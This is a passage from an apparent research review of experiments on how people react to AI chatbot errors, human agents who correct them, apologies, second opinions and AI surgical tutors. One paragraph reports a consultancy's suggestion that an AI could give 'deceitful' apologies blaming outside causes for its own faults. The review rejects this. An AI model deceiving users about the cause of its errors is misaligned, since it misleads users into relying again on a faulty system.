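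The model also gives little support to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the agent improved opinions of the service by easing frustration. The agent's effect on quality ratings through reduced frustration is −0.146 × −0.410, or about 0.06. Its direct effect, which passes through neither frustration nor the model's other mediator, is 0.284, nearly five times as large. Most of the benefit must have come from something else, such as gratitude for the apology or relief that a person was monitoring the chatbot.

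### The limits of a scripted agent

The lack of an error-free group matters because comparison with one can change how a result is interpreted. In *Catch Me if You Search*, the 560 participants judged both genuine and false answers. Those who ran their own web searches judged the false answers more harshly and rated the genuine ones as more accurate. If the study had used only false answers, searching might have seemed to make people suspicious of everything.

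Any part of the agent's message could have eased frustration, perhaps regardless of who delivered it. Chen and colleagues accept that they can't conclude that a human recovers the situation better than an AI would with the same words. Other researchers have made that comparison directly. The agent also had more to correct after six errors than after two, so some of the apparent buffering may come from the extra useful information in the correction.

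Because the agent appeared only at the end, the experiments don't test whether people feel calmer when they know from the start that help is available. They also don't test the effect of a long wait for a correction. A participant who read about the 16-litre capacity in the first answer got the correction within five minutes, whereas a real shopper might not discover the error until the parcel arrives.

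The scripted agent was also unusually easy to deal with. Its script already accounted for the chatbot's error, so nobody had to explain the problem, repeat a question or wait in a queue. Real customers often have to do all three, and theories of collaborative load predict that this effort can cancel out the benefit of help. But the scripted agent couldn't answer follow-up questions, as a competent human could have.

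The largest gap is the lack of data on cognitive load. In arguing for their hypotheses, Chen and colleagues describe users as facing a "dual burden of cognitive and affective load", but their questionnaire covers dissonance and frustration, not mental effort. The correction could have spared some participants from comparing the chatbot's claims with the product page, but it would have saved no effort for those who had already checked, and those who had believed the chatbot now had to revise three answers at once. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording what people do, such as which sources they consult and whether they revise their answers. In the rice-cooker experiments, counting how often participants went back to the product page would have been an easy way to measure checking, and a short questionnaire on cognitive load would have added less than a minute.

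The participants also had nothing at stake, since they were playing a role and the product was a cheap kitchen appliance. They were fairly young, with average ages of 30 and 34, and more than nine in ten had a university degree. People in other situations may react differently to AI errors. Chen and colleagues cite tourism research in which many consumers still chose AI-generated itineraries that contained errors, because they saw the AI's advice as more impartial and personal. An expert who corrected those itineraries would have had less frustration to relieve and might have frustrated the consumers.

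### Brief human help in travel booking

In Chen and colleagues' study, a human agent took over at the end of a conversation that a chatbot had handled. Huang, Markovitch and Stough (2024) studied a similar mix of chatbot and human service in *Can chatbot customer service match human service agents on customer satisfaction?*, focusing on customers' trust. In their travel-booking experiment, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, some customers dealt with a chatbot and then received brief reassurance from a human. Among people with little situational trust in chatbots (trust in them for the task at hand), this hybrid service scored lower than purely human service on every measure.

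Chen and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that even a short contribution from a human can substantially improve an encounter with a chatbot. The two findings are compatible if a hybrid service is better than a chatbot alone but worse than a person throughout. The first rice-cooker experiment is consistent with this, since the agent improved ratings after six errors, but they stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

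The travel-booking comparison, however, provides less evidence about AI errors. It compares two kinds of service rather than correct and incorrect answers, so it can't show whether human contact reduces the harm of a mistake. Satisfaction is also broader than frustration, and a customer may dislike dealing with a chatbot even when it books the correct flight.

Researchers could improve on the rice-cooker design by measuring trust in the chatbot before the conversation, to see whether the human agent helps mainly those who initially trusted the chatbot. Those who distrusted it from the start may mainly resent having had to use it, which a correction at the end doesn't address.

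## Experiments on the timing of human help and on who apologises

In the rice-cooker experiments, a human agent stepped in only after the chatbot had failed, and apologised on its behalf. A store could instead tell customers at the start that a person is available, or have the chatbot apologise for itself. Little research has tested the timing of human help. Many more experiments compare apologies from people and machines, though mostly for the apologiser's own mistakes.

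### Offering a person before or after the failure

An earlier study suggests that the offer of human help should come early. In *Chatbots and service failure*, Huang and Dootson (2022) examined how 145 participants responded to a chatbot's failure when a human employee was also available. They compared learning about the employee early in the chat, before anything had gone wrong, with learning only after the failure. Learning late led to more emotion-focused coping, which in turn led to more aggression. Emotion-focused coping means dealing with feelings about a problem, perhaps by venting them, while problem-focused coping means working on the problem itself, perhaps by rephrasing a question.

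A late offer of human help may anger customers because it shows them that they could have avoided the struggle. An early offer may give them a sense of control, as research on social support would predict. Neither explanation is certain, and comparing early with late offers can't show how either offer compares with no human help.

The result reversed among customers who felt they were participating heavily in the service. According to QUT, Dootson's university, these customers reacted with more emotion and aggression when the offer came early. Huang and Dootson suggest that such customers value a relationship with the company, and that an early mention of employees shows them the company has people available but chose to start them off with a machine.

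Nobody predicted this reversal, and 145 people is a small sample for establishing it. With equal numbers of people receiving the early and late offers, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations. If each group were also split into more and less involved halves, the timing effects in the two halves would have to differ by about 0.93 standard deviations for the study to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Few changes of wording in a chat have effects that large, so the reversal may be exaggerated or due to chance. Dootson still advises companies to mention the employee early, which seems reasonable for most customers.

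The rice-cooker agent reduced frustration despite arriving late. The two results are compatible, because late help can be worse than early help but still better than none. The agent also gave the right answers, whereas telling customers that somebody is available leaves them with the problem and another decision to make.

The type of error probably matters too. In QUT's example, the chatbot fails by misreading a request, which the customer usually notices at once. But a hallucination sounds plausible, so the shopper who believes the ¥279 price has no reason to call anyone, even if she learned early on that she could. Having a person on call may therefore help much less with hallucinations than with obvious failures.

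*AI Chatbots* found that customers in online shops were more aggressive towards highly humanlike chatbots than towards less humanlike ones when the failure occurred during the service, such as an inappropriate reply. When the outcome failed, as with a failed payment, aggression was high towards both. In the statistical model, disappointed expectations fully accounted for the difference between the chatbots. Mentioning a human employee early might therefore help by lowering customers' expectations of the chatbot. Delay may also reduce how much employees help, since the Taobao workers gave less help when they took over a chat because the customer was already frustrated.

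### The same mistake by an AI and by a human expert

Most experiments on the source of an error keep the mistake the same and vary who makes it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a similar experiment at the University of Wisconsin, in which 160 students made 14 forecasts about hospital room schedules with advice from a computer or a human specialist. Halfway through, the adviser gave bad advice. Use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the human's fell by about 5%.

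Two experiments published in *AI & Society* in 2026 added apologies to this comparison. According to *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of the research by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, participants received advice from either an AI or a human expert while estimating weights, which have a correct answer, or rating attractiveness, which is a matter of taste. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large, visible error. It then did nothing, gave a simple apology, or apologised and blamed either its own limitations (an internal attribution) or something else, such as the information it had received (an external attribution).

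The researchers measured reliance as weight on advice, which is usually calculated as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Reliance is measured as weight on advice, which is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for a person who adopts it completely. Among participants who received an apology, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. Suppose a participant guesses that an object weighs 60 kg and the adviser suggests 80 kg. With a weight on advice of 0.7 before the error, she would settle on 74 kg. After the error and the apology, she would settle on 65 kg if the adviser is an AI and about 67 kg if it is human. She relies much less on either adviser, though the drop is larger for the AI.

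Participants also rated their confidence in the advice, and these ratings often failed to follow their behaviour:

| Comparison | Reliance on the advice | Confidence in the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human, after an error and an apology | Fell further for the AI | No detectable difference |
| Weights or attractiveness, when the AI erred and apologised | Fell further for weights | No detectable difference |
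| AI's apology with a cause or without one | A cause helped for weights only | No detectable difference |
| AI or human blaming an outside cause, for weights | Recovered more for the AI | Recovered more for the AI |

A simple apology from the AI repaired neither reliance nor confidence. For weights, blaming external factors repaired reliance better than blaming the AI itself. OwnYourAI's explanation is that people assume an AI's competence is fixed, so an AI that admits its limitations seems likely to fail again. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) supports the claim that people assume this, with seven preregistered studies in which people believed that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes.

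The advantage of apologies that blame an outside cause is a poor reason to build them into an AI unless the cause is real. OwnYourAI suggests that "deceitful" apologies, which blame external factors for an internal fault, might be permissible in some settings, such as keeping a user calm during high-stakes navigation. But such an apology could lead the user to rely again on an AI that is about to make the same mistake.

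These experiments also provide only limited evidence about human help, because the human expert in them erred rather than helped. The smaller drop shows that people forgive an erring expert more readily than an erring AI, but it doesn't show that they would feel better if the expert corrected the AI.

### Whether people are angrier at the AI or at the human

Qin, Zhou and Zhong (2025) found what looks like the opposite result in *Why human mistakes hurt more*. Their experiment with 250 participants varied both the agent's identity (human or AI) and the severity of its error (low or high). Human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors at both levels of severity.

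They also asked how people perceived the AI's mind, using the distinction in mind perception research between experience, the capacity to feel, and agency, the capacity to plan and act. People who saw AI as having less experience than humans reacted more negatively to human errors than to AI errors. This difference was smaller among people who credited AI with more experience. Perceived agency made no significant difference. One interpretation is that people resent an error more when whoever made it could have cared about them and didn't.

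Qin and colleagues measured emotion, while the apology experiments measured reliance and confidence. These can easily move in opposite directions, because anger depends largely on whether someone is to blame, and reliance largely on whether the mistake is likely to happen again. The shopper could be furious with an employee who misquotes a price, because he ought to know the rules, and still ask him next time, yet she might not mind the chatbot's wrong price and still never use it again.

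The best test would measure both reactions in the same people. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert*, did this with 212 participants, who imagined buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares. In each scenario they had advice from an AI or a human expert, and in each the decision turned out badly. Half of the participants read that they had followed the advice, which proved wrong, and the other half that they had rejected advice that proved right. The averages among those who followed the wrong advice, on scales from 1 to 5, were:

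| | AI | Human expert | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.10 | 3.96 | 0.146 |
| Disappointment | 3.47 | 3.71 | 0.071 |
| Willingness to use the source again | 1.86 | 2.04 | 0.188 |

People were slightly more disappointed by the expert and slightly less willing to return to the AI, as we would expect if both earlier results are right. But the difference in regret was in the opposite direction, and chance could explain all three differences. The emotion scales were also poor, with internal consistency (how well the questions on a scale agree with one another) ranging from 0.26 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. Reliability that low shrinks an observed difference, in standard deviations, to between about half and 70% of its true size. The study also didn't measure the angrier emotions related to regret, although having a human at fault should affect anger the most.

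Its clearest result is that willingness to use the source again differed more between right and wrong advice than between human and AI advice. Willingness averaged 3.75 when people had rejected advice that was right and 1.95 when they had followed advice that was wrong, a gap of 1.80 points. The gap between human and AI advice was 0.29 points. People had always rejected the right advice and followed the wrong advice, so the larger gap may partly reflect a sense of responsibility. Who gave the advice mattered more for the shares, where willingness was 3.32 for the expert and 2.69 for the AI.

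Studies of companies' reputations fit the idea that people blame humans more than algorithms. McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri* reports ten studies with 2,999 participants, in which algorithms' errors generally damaged a brand less than people's errors did. In one, participants read about an investment firm's costly mistake and rated the firm from 0 to 7. The average rating was 4.55 if an algorithm was at fault and 3.63 if a person was. Participants held the firm less responsible for the algorithm's mistake.

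People can still get angry at machines, though. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, describes experiments in which more than 6,000 participants could pay to punish whoever had treated them unfairly. They retaliated against machines as often as against humans. People may care less about whether a human or a machine is at fault when money is divided unfairly than when an answer is wrong.

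The harsher treatment of AI in studies of reliance also has limits. In two experiments on statistical forecasts, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) found that the difference disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. The Week's *As the status quo shifts we're becoming more forgiving* (2025) argues that people were partly resisting a change in the status quo, and that they forgive algorithms more as algorithms become normal. If so, the figures from Wisconsin may overstate how quickly people abandon an AI today.

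Telling shoppers that an employee supervises a store's chatbot may make them feel safer, but it may also lead them to attribute the chatbot's errors to the employee's negligence. Kim and colleagues' course-planning experiment suggests that this could happen, since participants' judgements still focused on the human adviser even when an AI visibly helped.

### Apologies from employees, chatbots and chatbots that seem human

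If an employee and the chatbot gave the shopper the same apology and the same correct price, the employee might seem more sincere, but only if the shopper believed that a human wrote the message. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, describes a preregistered experiment by researchers in Shenzhen and Cardiff in which 546 people, mostly students, played an instructor who receives a student's apology. The message came with a clear clue, an ambiguous clue or no clue that AI had helped to write it. Participants rated it less sincere with a clue, and least sincere with a clear one. The effect was fairly large, with the clue accounting for about 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings once the design's other factors are set aside (partial eta squared = 0.138).

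Participants who first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation became more suspicious of a later message, even though it contained no clue that AI had written it. This is a problem for customer service, where customers have usually just dealt with a chatbot and so been reminded that machines can write. An employee who posts a polished apology within seconds, as the rice-cooker agent did, could be mistaken for another program.

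A store that passes off a chatbot's apology as an employee's might go unnoticed, but it could lose customers' trust if someone else reveals it. Lee cites an experiment with 647 people in which recipients hardly suspected AI when nothing hinted at it. In another set of 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, trust fell most when a third party revealed that someone had used AI. Most of this research concerns people who used AI to write their own messages, so the results may be different for a company's chatbot.

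A human has another advantage in taking over from a chatbot. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found that an AI's error made people doubt other AI systems, and that comparable human errors caused less widespread doubt. People seemed to think that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. If a store replaces a failed chatbot with a better one, customers may therefore distrust the new one before it has answered anything, and they would probably distrust an employee less.

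AI that seems human may provide some of the comfort of dealing with a person. *Anger Against the Algorithm* tested generative AI assistants for workers in a two-by-two experiment with 210 participants that varied perceived humanness and error. An assistant that seemed more human also seemed more reliable, and its error caused less anger and frustration. *When chatbots cause trouble* likewise found that customers were more inclined to avoid a brand when a less humanlike chatbot was responsible for a failure. A sociable conversational style reduced avoidance further among humanlike chatbots, and failures in critical services increased it.

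Yet humanlike chatbots attracted more aggression in the online shops described earlier. *Expressive robots engage people more* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a similar drawback for a humanoid robot that nodded, gestured and made eye contact. People engaged with it more deeply, but its social behaviour also appeared to raise their expectations, and its mistakes did more social damage. Human cues may soften an error that people regard as ordinary and aggravate one that contradicts what the cues led them to expect. A chatbot that greets a shopper like an attentive assistant and then ignores her question makes the second kind of error. The effect of seeming human therefore varies too much to serve as a proxy for the effect of having a human there.

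### The wording of a machine's apology

Harland and colleagues' review lists twelve components an apology can contain, including accepting responsibility, explaining the cause, promising to improve and offering a remedy. The distinction matters here because a machine can offer a remedy as well as any employee can, but its expression of regret may not be believable.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) showed 162 participants pairs of chatbot responses, each made up of an error, an apology and a resolution. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error. When the error was biased output, they preferred an empathic apology that acknowledged the emotional impact. They had no clear preference for hallucinations, the kind of error in the shopper's case, although they considered these errors serious. Preferring an apology also doesn't show that it would leave users less frustrated.

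Emotional support seems to do more when the subject is personal. Chen, Luo and Yin studied failures by AI doctors in online health consultations. Their experiment, with 512 participants, varied whom the AI blamed, whether it offered information or emotional support, and whether it seemed human. Accepting the blame, giving emotional support and seeming human each improved the repair of trust. A patient who gets a wrong answer about her health has worries that the right answer may not settle, which is seldom true of a customer who gets a wrong answer about a coupon.

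The benefit of accepting blame appears to contradict the weight-estimation results, where blaming an outside cause worked better. Human likeness may explain part of the difference. In an investment game with 193 participants, *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* found that humanlike agents repaired trust better by taking the blame. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an experiment with only 37 participants, also found that people thought AI agents were more intelligent and likeable when the agents sincerely accepted blame. People may expect a humanlike agent to apologise as a person would, and may want a plain tool to tell them whether the fault will recur.

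Tone helps less when errors are serious or frequent. In four experiments with 1,919 people, summarised by the newsletter Science Says, self-deprecating jokes made people more forgiving of an AI's mistakes, chiefly minor ones such as recommending the wrong product. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust in robots, three in which they didn't and one in which they damaged it. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes an experiment that compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises. After three mistakes, none of them fully restored trust. The rice-cooker chatbot made six mistakes, and ratings of its service stayed low even when a human apologised.

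*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* argues that explanations suit errors of competence better than a generic acknowledgement does, but that they can also add cognitive load and distract people from what matters. For the shopper, a message that gives the correct price and then the reason would probably be easier to use than one that opens with three sentences of regret.

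### How far timing, source and content explain the benefit

The content of human help probably explains most of its benefit after an AI error. In the estimation experiments, an apology alone from an AI repaired nothing, but adding the right information restored some reliance. In Stachowicz and Idzikowska's scenarios, accuracy mattered more than who the adviser was. This is an inference from several kinds of study, since none of them compared the same correction of an AI's error from a human and from a machine.

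Whether the source is a human or an AI seems to matter less, and the effect depends on the outcome measured. People initially see a human as more sincere and keep relying on a human more after a mistake, but they get angrier if they hold the human responsible. An agent who corrects a chatbot should gain these benefits and avoid the extra anger, provided that customers don't see the chatbot's failure as the agent's own. The evidence that timing matters comes mainly from Huang and Dootson's 145 participants, and even in that study the best moment depended on the customer. Telling customers early that human help is available is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

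None of these experiments measured cognitive load, for which the relative importance of timing and the sender's identity could well be different. Timing might matter most, since an early check saves the shopper more work than a late one. The sender's identity should hardly matter unless the shopper trusts a human's correction enough to stop checking.

One experiment could separate these influences by varying three things independently: whether people learn of the help before or after the error, whether the message carries a human's name or the AI's, and whether it contains the right answer or only an apology. It would also need matching groups whose AI made no error. Detecting a buffering effect of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 1,400 people, several times as many as most of the experiments on emotion had.

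## Experiments that place a second opinion beside wrong AI advice

In most of the experiments above, help or an apology came after the AI's mistake. An expert can also advise alongside the AI, so that the user sees both opinions before deciding and may never act on the error. But researchers who study this arrangement mostly count wrong decisions, and a user can decide correctly and still find it tiring or upsetting to choose between two advisers.

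### A second opinion on every question

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested whether a second opinion reduces over-reliance (following an AI when it is wrong) or under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). In three preregistered experiments, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI also judged every review and got 15 right. The researchers kept the AI mediocre so that they could study its mistakes, and current models would do far better.

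The second opinions came from non-expert peers, other workers who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's verdicts. The researchers chose three groups of peers, who agreed with the AI on 77%, 50% and 30% of the reviews. The published figures imply that the group that agreed with the AI most often was right about 72% of the reviews, and the group that agreed least often about 42%, which is worse than chance.

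The first experiment had 428 participants. Those who saw a peer's opinion on every review followed the AI's wrong verdicts less often than those who saw only the AI, but they also rejected more of its right ones. With the peers who agreed most often, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the overall change in accuracy was

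0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1 = −1.6 percentage points,

which is too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero. If people reacted in the same way to a better AI, the second opinion would do more harm. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about 5 points, and it would help only if the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, lists second opinions among the interventions with positive results. In this experiment, that was true of over-reliance but not of accuracy.

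Lu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the decisions on individual reviews. The table shows the model's estimates for the peers who agreed most often, converted into the chance that a typical participant followed the AI.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Peer agrees with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Peer disagrees with the AI | 67% | 55% |

When a peer disagreed with the AI, participants were 20 percentage points less likely to follow it if it was right and 24 points less likely if it was wrong, so they could hardly tell a justified objection from a mistaken one. Oddly, they were also less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice when a peer agreed with it, perhaps because any second opinion reminded them that the AI could be wrong.

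An expert should do better than these peers, because an expert would seldom object when the AI was right. But the improvement would come from the expert's accuracy, and users would probably still be poor at judging who was right in a particular dispute.

In the second experiment, 516 people saw opinions from the same pool of peers, but the researchers told some of them that the opinions came from another AI. Two of the four groups with second opinions were less accurate than the group with only the AI. The stated source made no detectable difference, but an anonymous worker has little authority, so the result may not hold when the second opinion comes from an expert.

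Lu and colleagues recorded decision times and confidence but did not measure cognitive load or emotion. In the first experiment, participants took longer to decide when their peers agreed with the AI half the time or less, which fits the theory that reconciling two opinions takes effort. Participants whose peers disagreed with the AI most often were also more confident in their correct decisions than people with no second opinion, so conflicting advice doesn't always leave people unsure.

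Decision time is a poor proxy for cognitive load here. Participants spent only about 5 to 8 seconds on reviews of nearly 300 words, and they would have had to read more than 2,000 words a minute to finish one in that time. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the second opinion as a shortcut for judging how far to trust the AI. If so, the second opinion could have lowered their load even though it slightly lengthened their decisions.

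### Second opinions on request

In the third experiment, with 336 participants, two of the three groups could click a button to see a peer's opinion. Most people in those groups never clicked it. Across everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose, and over-reliance didn't fall detectably.

The results look better among people who used the button to ask for a second opinion. In the group whose peers usually agreed with the AI, 31 people asked for at least one opinion. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar person who had no button. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong verdicts 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and their under-reliance didn't rise significantly. Among the 44 people who asked for opinions from peers who usually disagreed with the AI, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose.

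This is weak evidence that giving second opinions only on request avoids the under-reliance that comes with always showing them. With 31 pairs, the researchers could easily have missed a rise in under-reliance. People who ask for a second opinion may also be more sceptical of AI to begin with, and matching people on age, education and similar traits wouldn't remove that difference.

People also weren't good at asking for a second opinion when they needed one. In the group with mostly agreeing peers, those who used the button asked for a second opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. Across both groups, the tendency to ask more often when the AI was wrong could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

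Decisions took longer overall when second opinions appeared automatically, but not when people had a button to request them. Lu and colleagues didn't ask whether people found the button reassuring, so the experiment can't show whether having it makes AI errors less stressful for people who never use it.

### Advisers presented as experts

In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked participants whether health headlines were true and whether they would share them. Participants could see earlier readers' judgements, including one marked with a graduation cap as an expert's. The researchers varied whether an AI's verdict also appeared.

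An accurate AI helped people tell true headlines from false ones, and it helped most when it disagreed with the expert. The benefit was similar whether participants read that the expert's qualifications were verified or only claimed. In exploratory analyses, the AI's verdict had a larger total effect than the expert's on what people believed and shared. Part of the AI's influence was indirect, because it also swayed the earlier readers whose opinions participants saw.

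These experiments don't establish that people generally give an AI more weight than an expert. In the first two, the AI was always right, so people did well to follow it. Only the third included AI errors, with one AI that was right 80% of the time and another that was right 55%. People couldn't tell which verdicts were wrong, and the wrong ones misled them. If people do generally give an AI more weight, an expert's objection may not be enough to save them from the AI's error.

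The expert also gave only a verdict, with no explanation. An agent who explains that the platform allows one discount per purchase gives the shopper a reason she can check, which would probably influence her more than an icon. The participants reported their judgements, confidence and willingness to share, none of which measures cognitive load or emotion.

In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the label "expert" alone by giving laypeople the same kind of advice under different labels. Participants looked at X-rays, each with a one-line verdict on whether a bone was broken, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The verdicts supposedly came from an AI or other participants in one experiment, and from an AI or trained radiologists in the other, where 60% of the verdicts were right. Each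 experiment had 46 participants after exclusions.

In the radiologist experiment, people agreed with wrong advice on 22% of the X-rays with a broken bone and 10% of those without one. Labeling advice about broken bones as a radiologist's rather than the AI's didn't detectably change how often people agreed with it. The only reported difference was for correct advice about unbroken bones, which people agreed with 92% of the time when it was labeled as a radiologist's and 88% of the time when it was labeled as the AI's. The best-fitting statistical model also showed no sign that the label had a different effect when the advice was wrong.

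So the label did little to lead people into errors. But the researchers had chosen the fractures that were easiest to see, and participants could often check the advice by looking at the image. A user who can't check an answer would probably defer to an expert more, even when the expert is wrong.

Van Maanen and colleagues reported no measure of load or emotion, but they analysed response times. In one experiment, people responded 47 milliseconds faster to advice from "radiologists" than to advice from an AI. In the other, they responded 90 milliseconds faster to advice from "other participants" than from an AI, so the expert label brought no extra gain in speed.

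The researchers attribute the delay to caution. In their model, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. The threshold tended to be higher for AI advice. Support for this finding was weaker in the radiologist experiment, where the probability that the AI's threshold was higher ranged from 31% to 83% depending on the type of response (50% would mean no difference). Even if people are more cautious with an AI, a difference of a twentieth of a second is a poor measure of how hard they found the task. Participants saw only one adviser at a time, so they never had to choose between a radiologist and an AI that disagreed.

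### The effort of weighing each opinion

Wolczynski and colleagues measured cognitive load directly in an experiment that withheld some advice instead of adding more. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each time, they made a choice, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds. One group received advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI abstained on two decisions and displayed "No advice available." At the end, everyone answered three questions about mental demand, adapted from a questionnaire by Klepsch and colleagues.

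The effect depended on how skilled people believed they were. Among the quarter of participants who rated their financial skills highest, the average burden was 2.64 out of 5 when the AI always gave advice and 2.14 when it sometimes abstained. Among the rest, it was 2.81 in both cases. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.024).

If confident users find the task easier with fewer opinions, a human expert who adds an opinion to every AI answer will probably increase their load. Less confident users may not notice the addition. This is an extrapolation, because the AI's advice was always right and no human expert took part.

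The contradictions may also have mattered more than the amount of advice. On two decisions, the AI that always gave advice recommended a different good option, even to people who had already chosen well. Wolczynski and colleagues found that the number of disagreements didn't predict how readily confident users accepted later advice, but this check did not cover load. A human expert who contradicts a wrong AI creates this kind of disagreement.

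Constant advice also seems to lose influence over confident users. When their first choice was wrong, those who received constant advice accepted the AI's recommendation 57% of the time at first and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. If an expert comments on every answer, users could likewise stop listening before a serious error appears.

Lower cognitive burden probably explains only a small part of the rise in acceptance among confident users, although Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to it. In the final two decisions, these users accepted 53% of recommendations if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38% if it hadn't. Lower burden accounted for about 2.3 points of that 15-point gap. They estimated almost no other effect of abstention, but their statistical model treated any such effect as the same for everyone. Acceptance rose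 by 15 points among confident users and fell by 5 among the other three-quarters of participants, so the changes cancel out in the average.

The results don't cover emotion, and people answered the load questions only once, after all eight decisions. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people answered questions about load and pressure to conform after making 50 predictions with advice from several AIs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice whose parts could conflict, averaged ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration into one score, which therefore mixes load with emotion.

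### Experts who rely on the same evidence as the AI

A second opinion is most useful when the second adviser makes different mistakes from the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effects of correlation neglect, the error of treating two sources as independent when they share some evidence. Its mathematical model describes a person combining her own information with an AI's advice, but the same reasoning applies to a user combining an AI's advice with an expert's.

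One of their examples concerns a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags her, the probability that she is ill is 6.5%. If both flag her and their errors are independent, the probability is 83%.

Now suppose the doctor reads the same X-ray the same way as the AI and flags exactly the same patients. The second flag then adds no information, so the probability that a flagged patient is ill is still 6.5%, or about 1 in 15. A patient who thinks the two opinions are independent will wrongly believe she is very probably ill.

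Most experts share only part of their evidence with the AI. Amin and colleagues describe the reliability of each source by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Applied to a user with two advisers, their formula for her expected squared error is

1/T + 2λτ/T²,

where T is the combined precision of the user's prior knowledge, the AI and the expert, τ is the expert's precision, and λ is the share of the expert's evidence that the AI already has. The first term is the error the user expects if she assumes that the sources are independent. The second is the additional error caused by the overlap.

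Suppose the user's prior knowledge and the AI each have a precision of 1 and the expert has a precision of 0.5. With the AI alone, the user's expected error is 1/2, or 0.50. A fully independent expert would reduce it to 1/2.5, or 0.40. But if the AI already has 80% of the expert's evidence, the error is 0.40 + 0.128, or about 0.53. The user is then slightly worse off than without the expert, yet believes her error has fallen to 0.40. In this model, a second opinion can do harm only if more than half of its evidence is shared with the AI, and an expert who knows enough helps even then.

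A second opinion is a weaker check on an AI when both rely on the same evidence. In the film-review experiments, the peers who agreed with the AI most often were right on 82% of the reviews it judged correctly, but on only 40% of those it got wrong. They had read the same text as the AI, and what misled it often misled them too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists overlooked this kind of overlap. They treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own information, although they also gave those predictions too little weight.

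WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about research by Amin and colleagues, reports that some under-trust in the AI can partly offset correlation neglect. Warning users about an AI's weaknesses may therefore help more than adding an expert who has no new information.

The model involves no participants and no measure of load or emotion, but it suggests that an expert who agrees with the AI will make users more confident, whether or not the expert's opinion is independent. If both are wrong, the user may feel less strain until she discovers the error. For example, if the shopper's agent relies on the same out-of-date help page as the chatbot, the agent will confirm the ¥279 price, and the shopper will be reassured until she reaches the checkout. An agent who tries both discounts at the checkout would find the mistake.

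## Randomised trials of human instructors and AI tutors

Experiments on second opinions seldom record how people feel. Three trials at McGill University in Montreal are more relevant here. Researchers randomly assigned medical students to learn a simulated brain operation from an AI tutor, a human instructor or a human using the AI's data, and two of the trials measured both cognitive load and emotion.

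The researchers in these trials treat the AI's feedback as correct and don't vary whether it is right. An "error" in the trials is a student's mistake with the instruments. The trials therefore fill only the column of the question's two-by-two design in which the AI is right. That column still matters because it can reveal an expert like the "irritating expert" in the invented scores.

### Separating a human voice from expert judgement

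*Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) studied 87 students in the early years of medical school. In virtual reality, the students removed a brain tumour with an aspirator, which sucks away tissue, and bipolar forceps, which seal bleeding vessels. An AI program called the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS) compared their performance with an expert benchmark five times a second. It registered an error when a student was more than one standard deviation from the benchmark for over a second.

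Each student did a five-minute practice operation six times, with help on the second to fifth attempts, and then a 13-minute realistic operation without help. The three groups received the help in different ways:

- AI tutor (30 students): ICEMS spoke one of six fixed commands, such as "Keeping your instruments closer together will improve your performance."
- Script-reading human (29 students): coloured indicators told a neurosurgery resident which error ICEMS had detected, and the resident spoke the same command word for word.
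- Personalised expert (28 students): another resident saw the same indicators but chose what to say.

Students in the script-reading group got the same information in the same words as the AI tutor's students, so any difference between these two groups should come from a human's voice and presence. Any further gain in the third group should come from expert judgement about what to tell the student, though ICEMS still prompted the corrections in all three groups.

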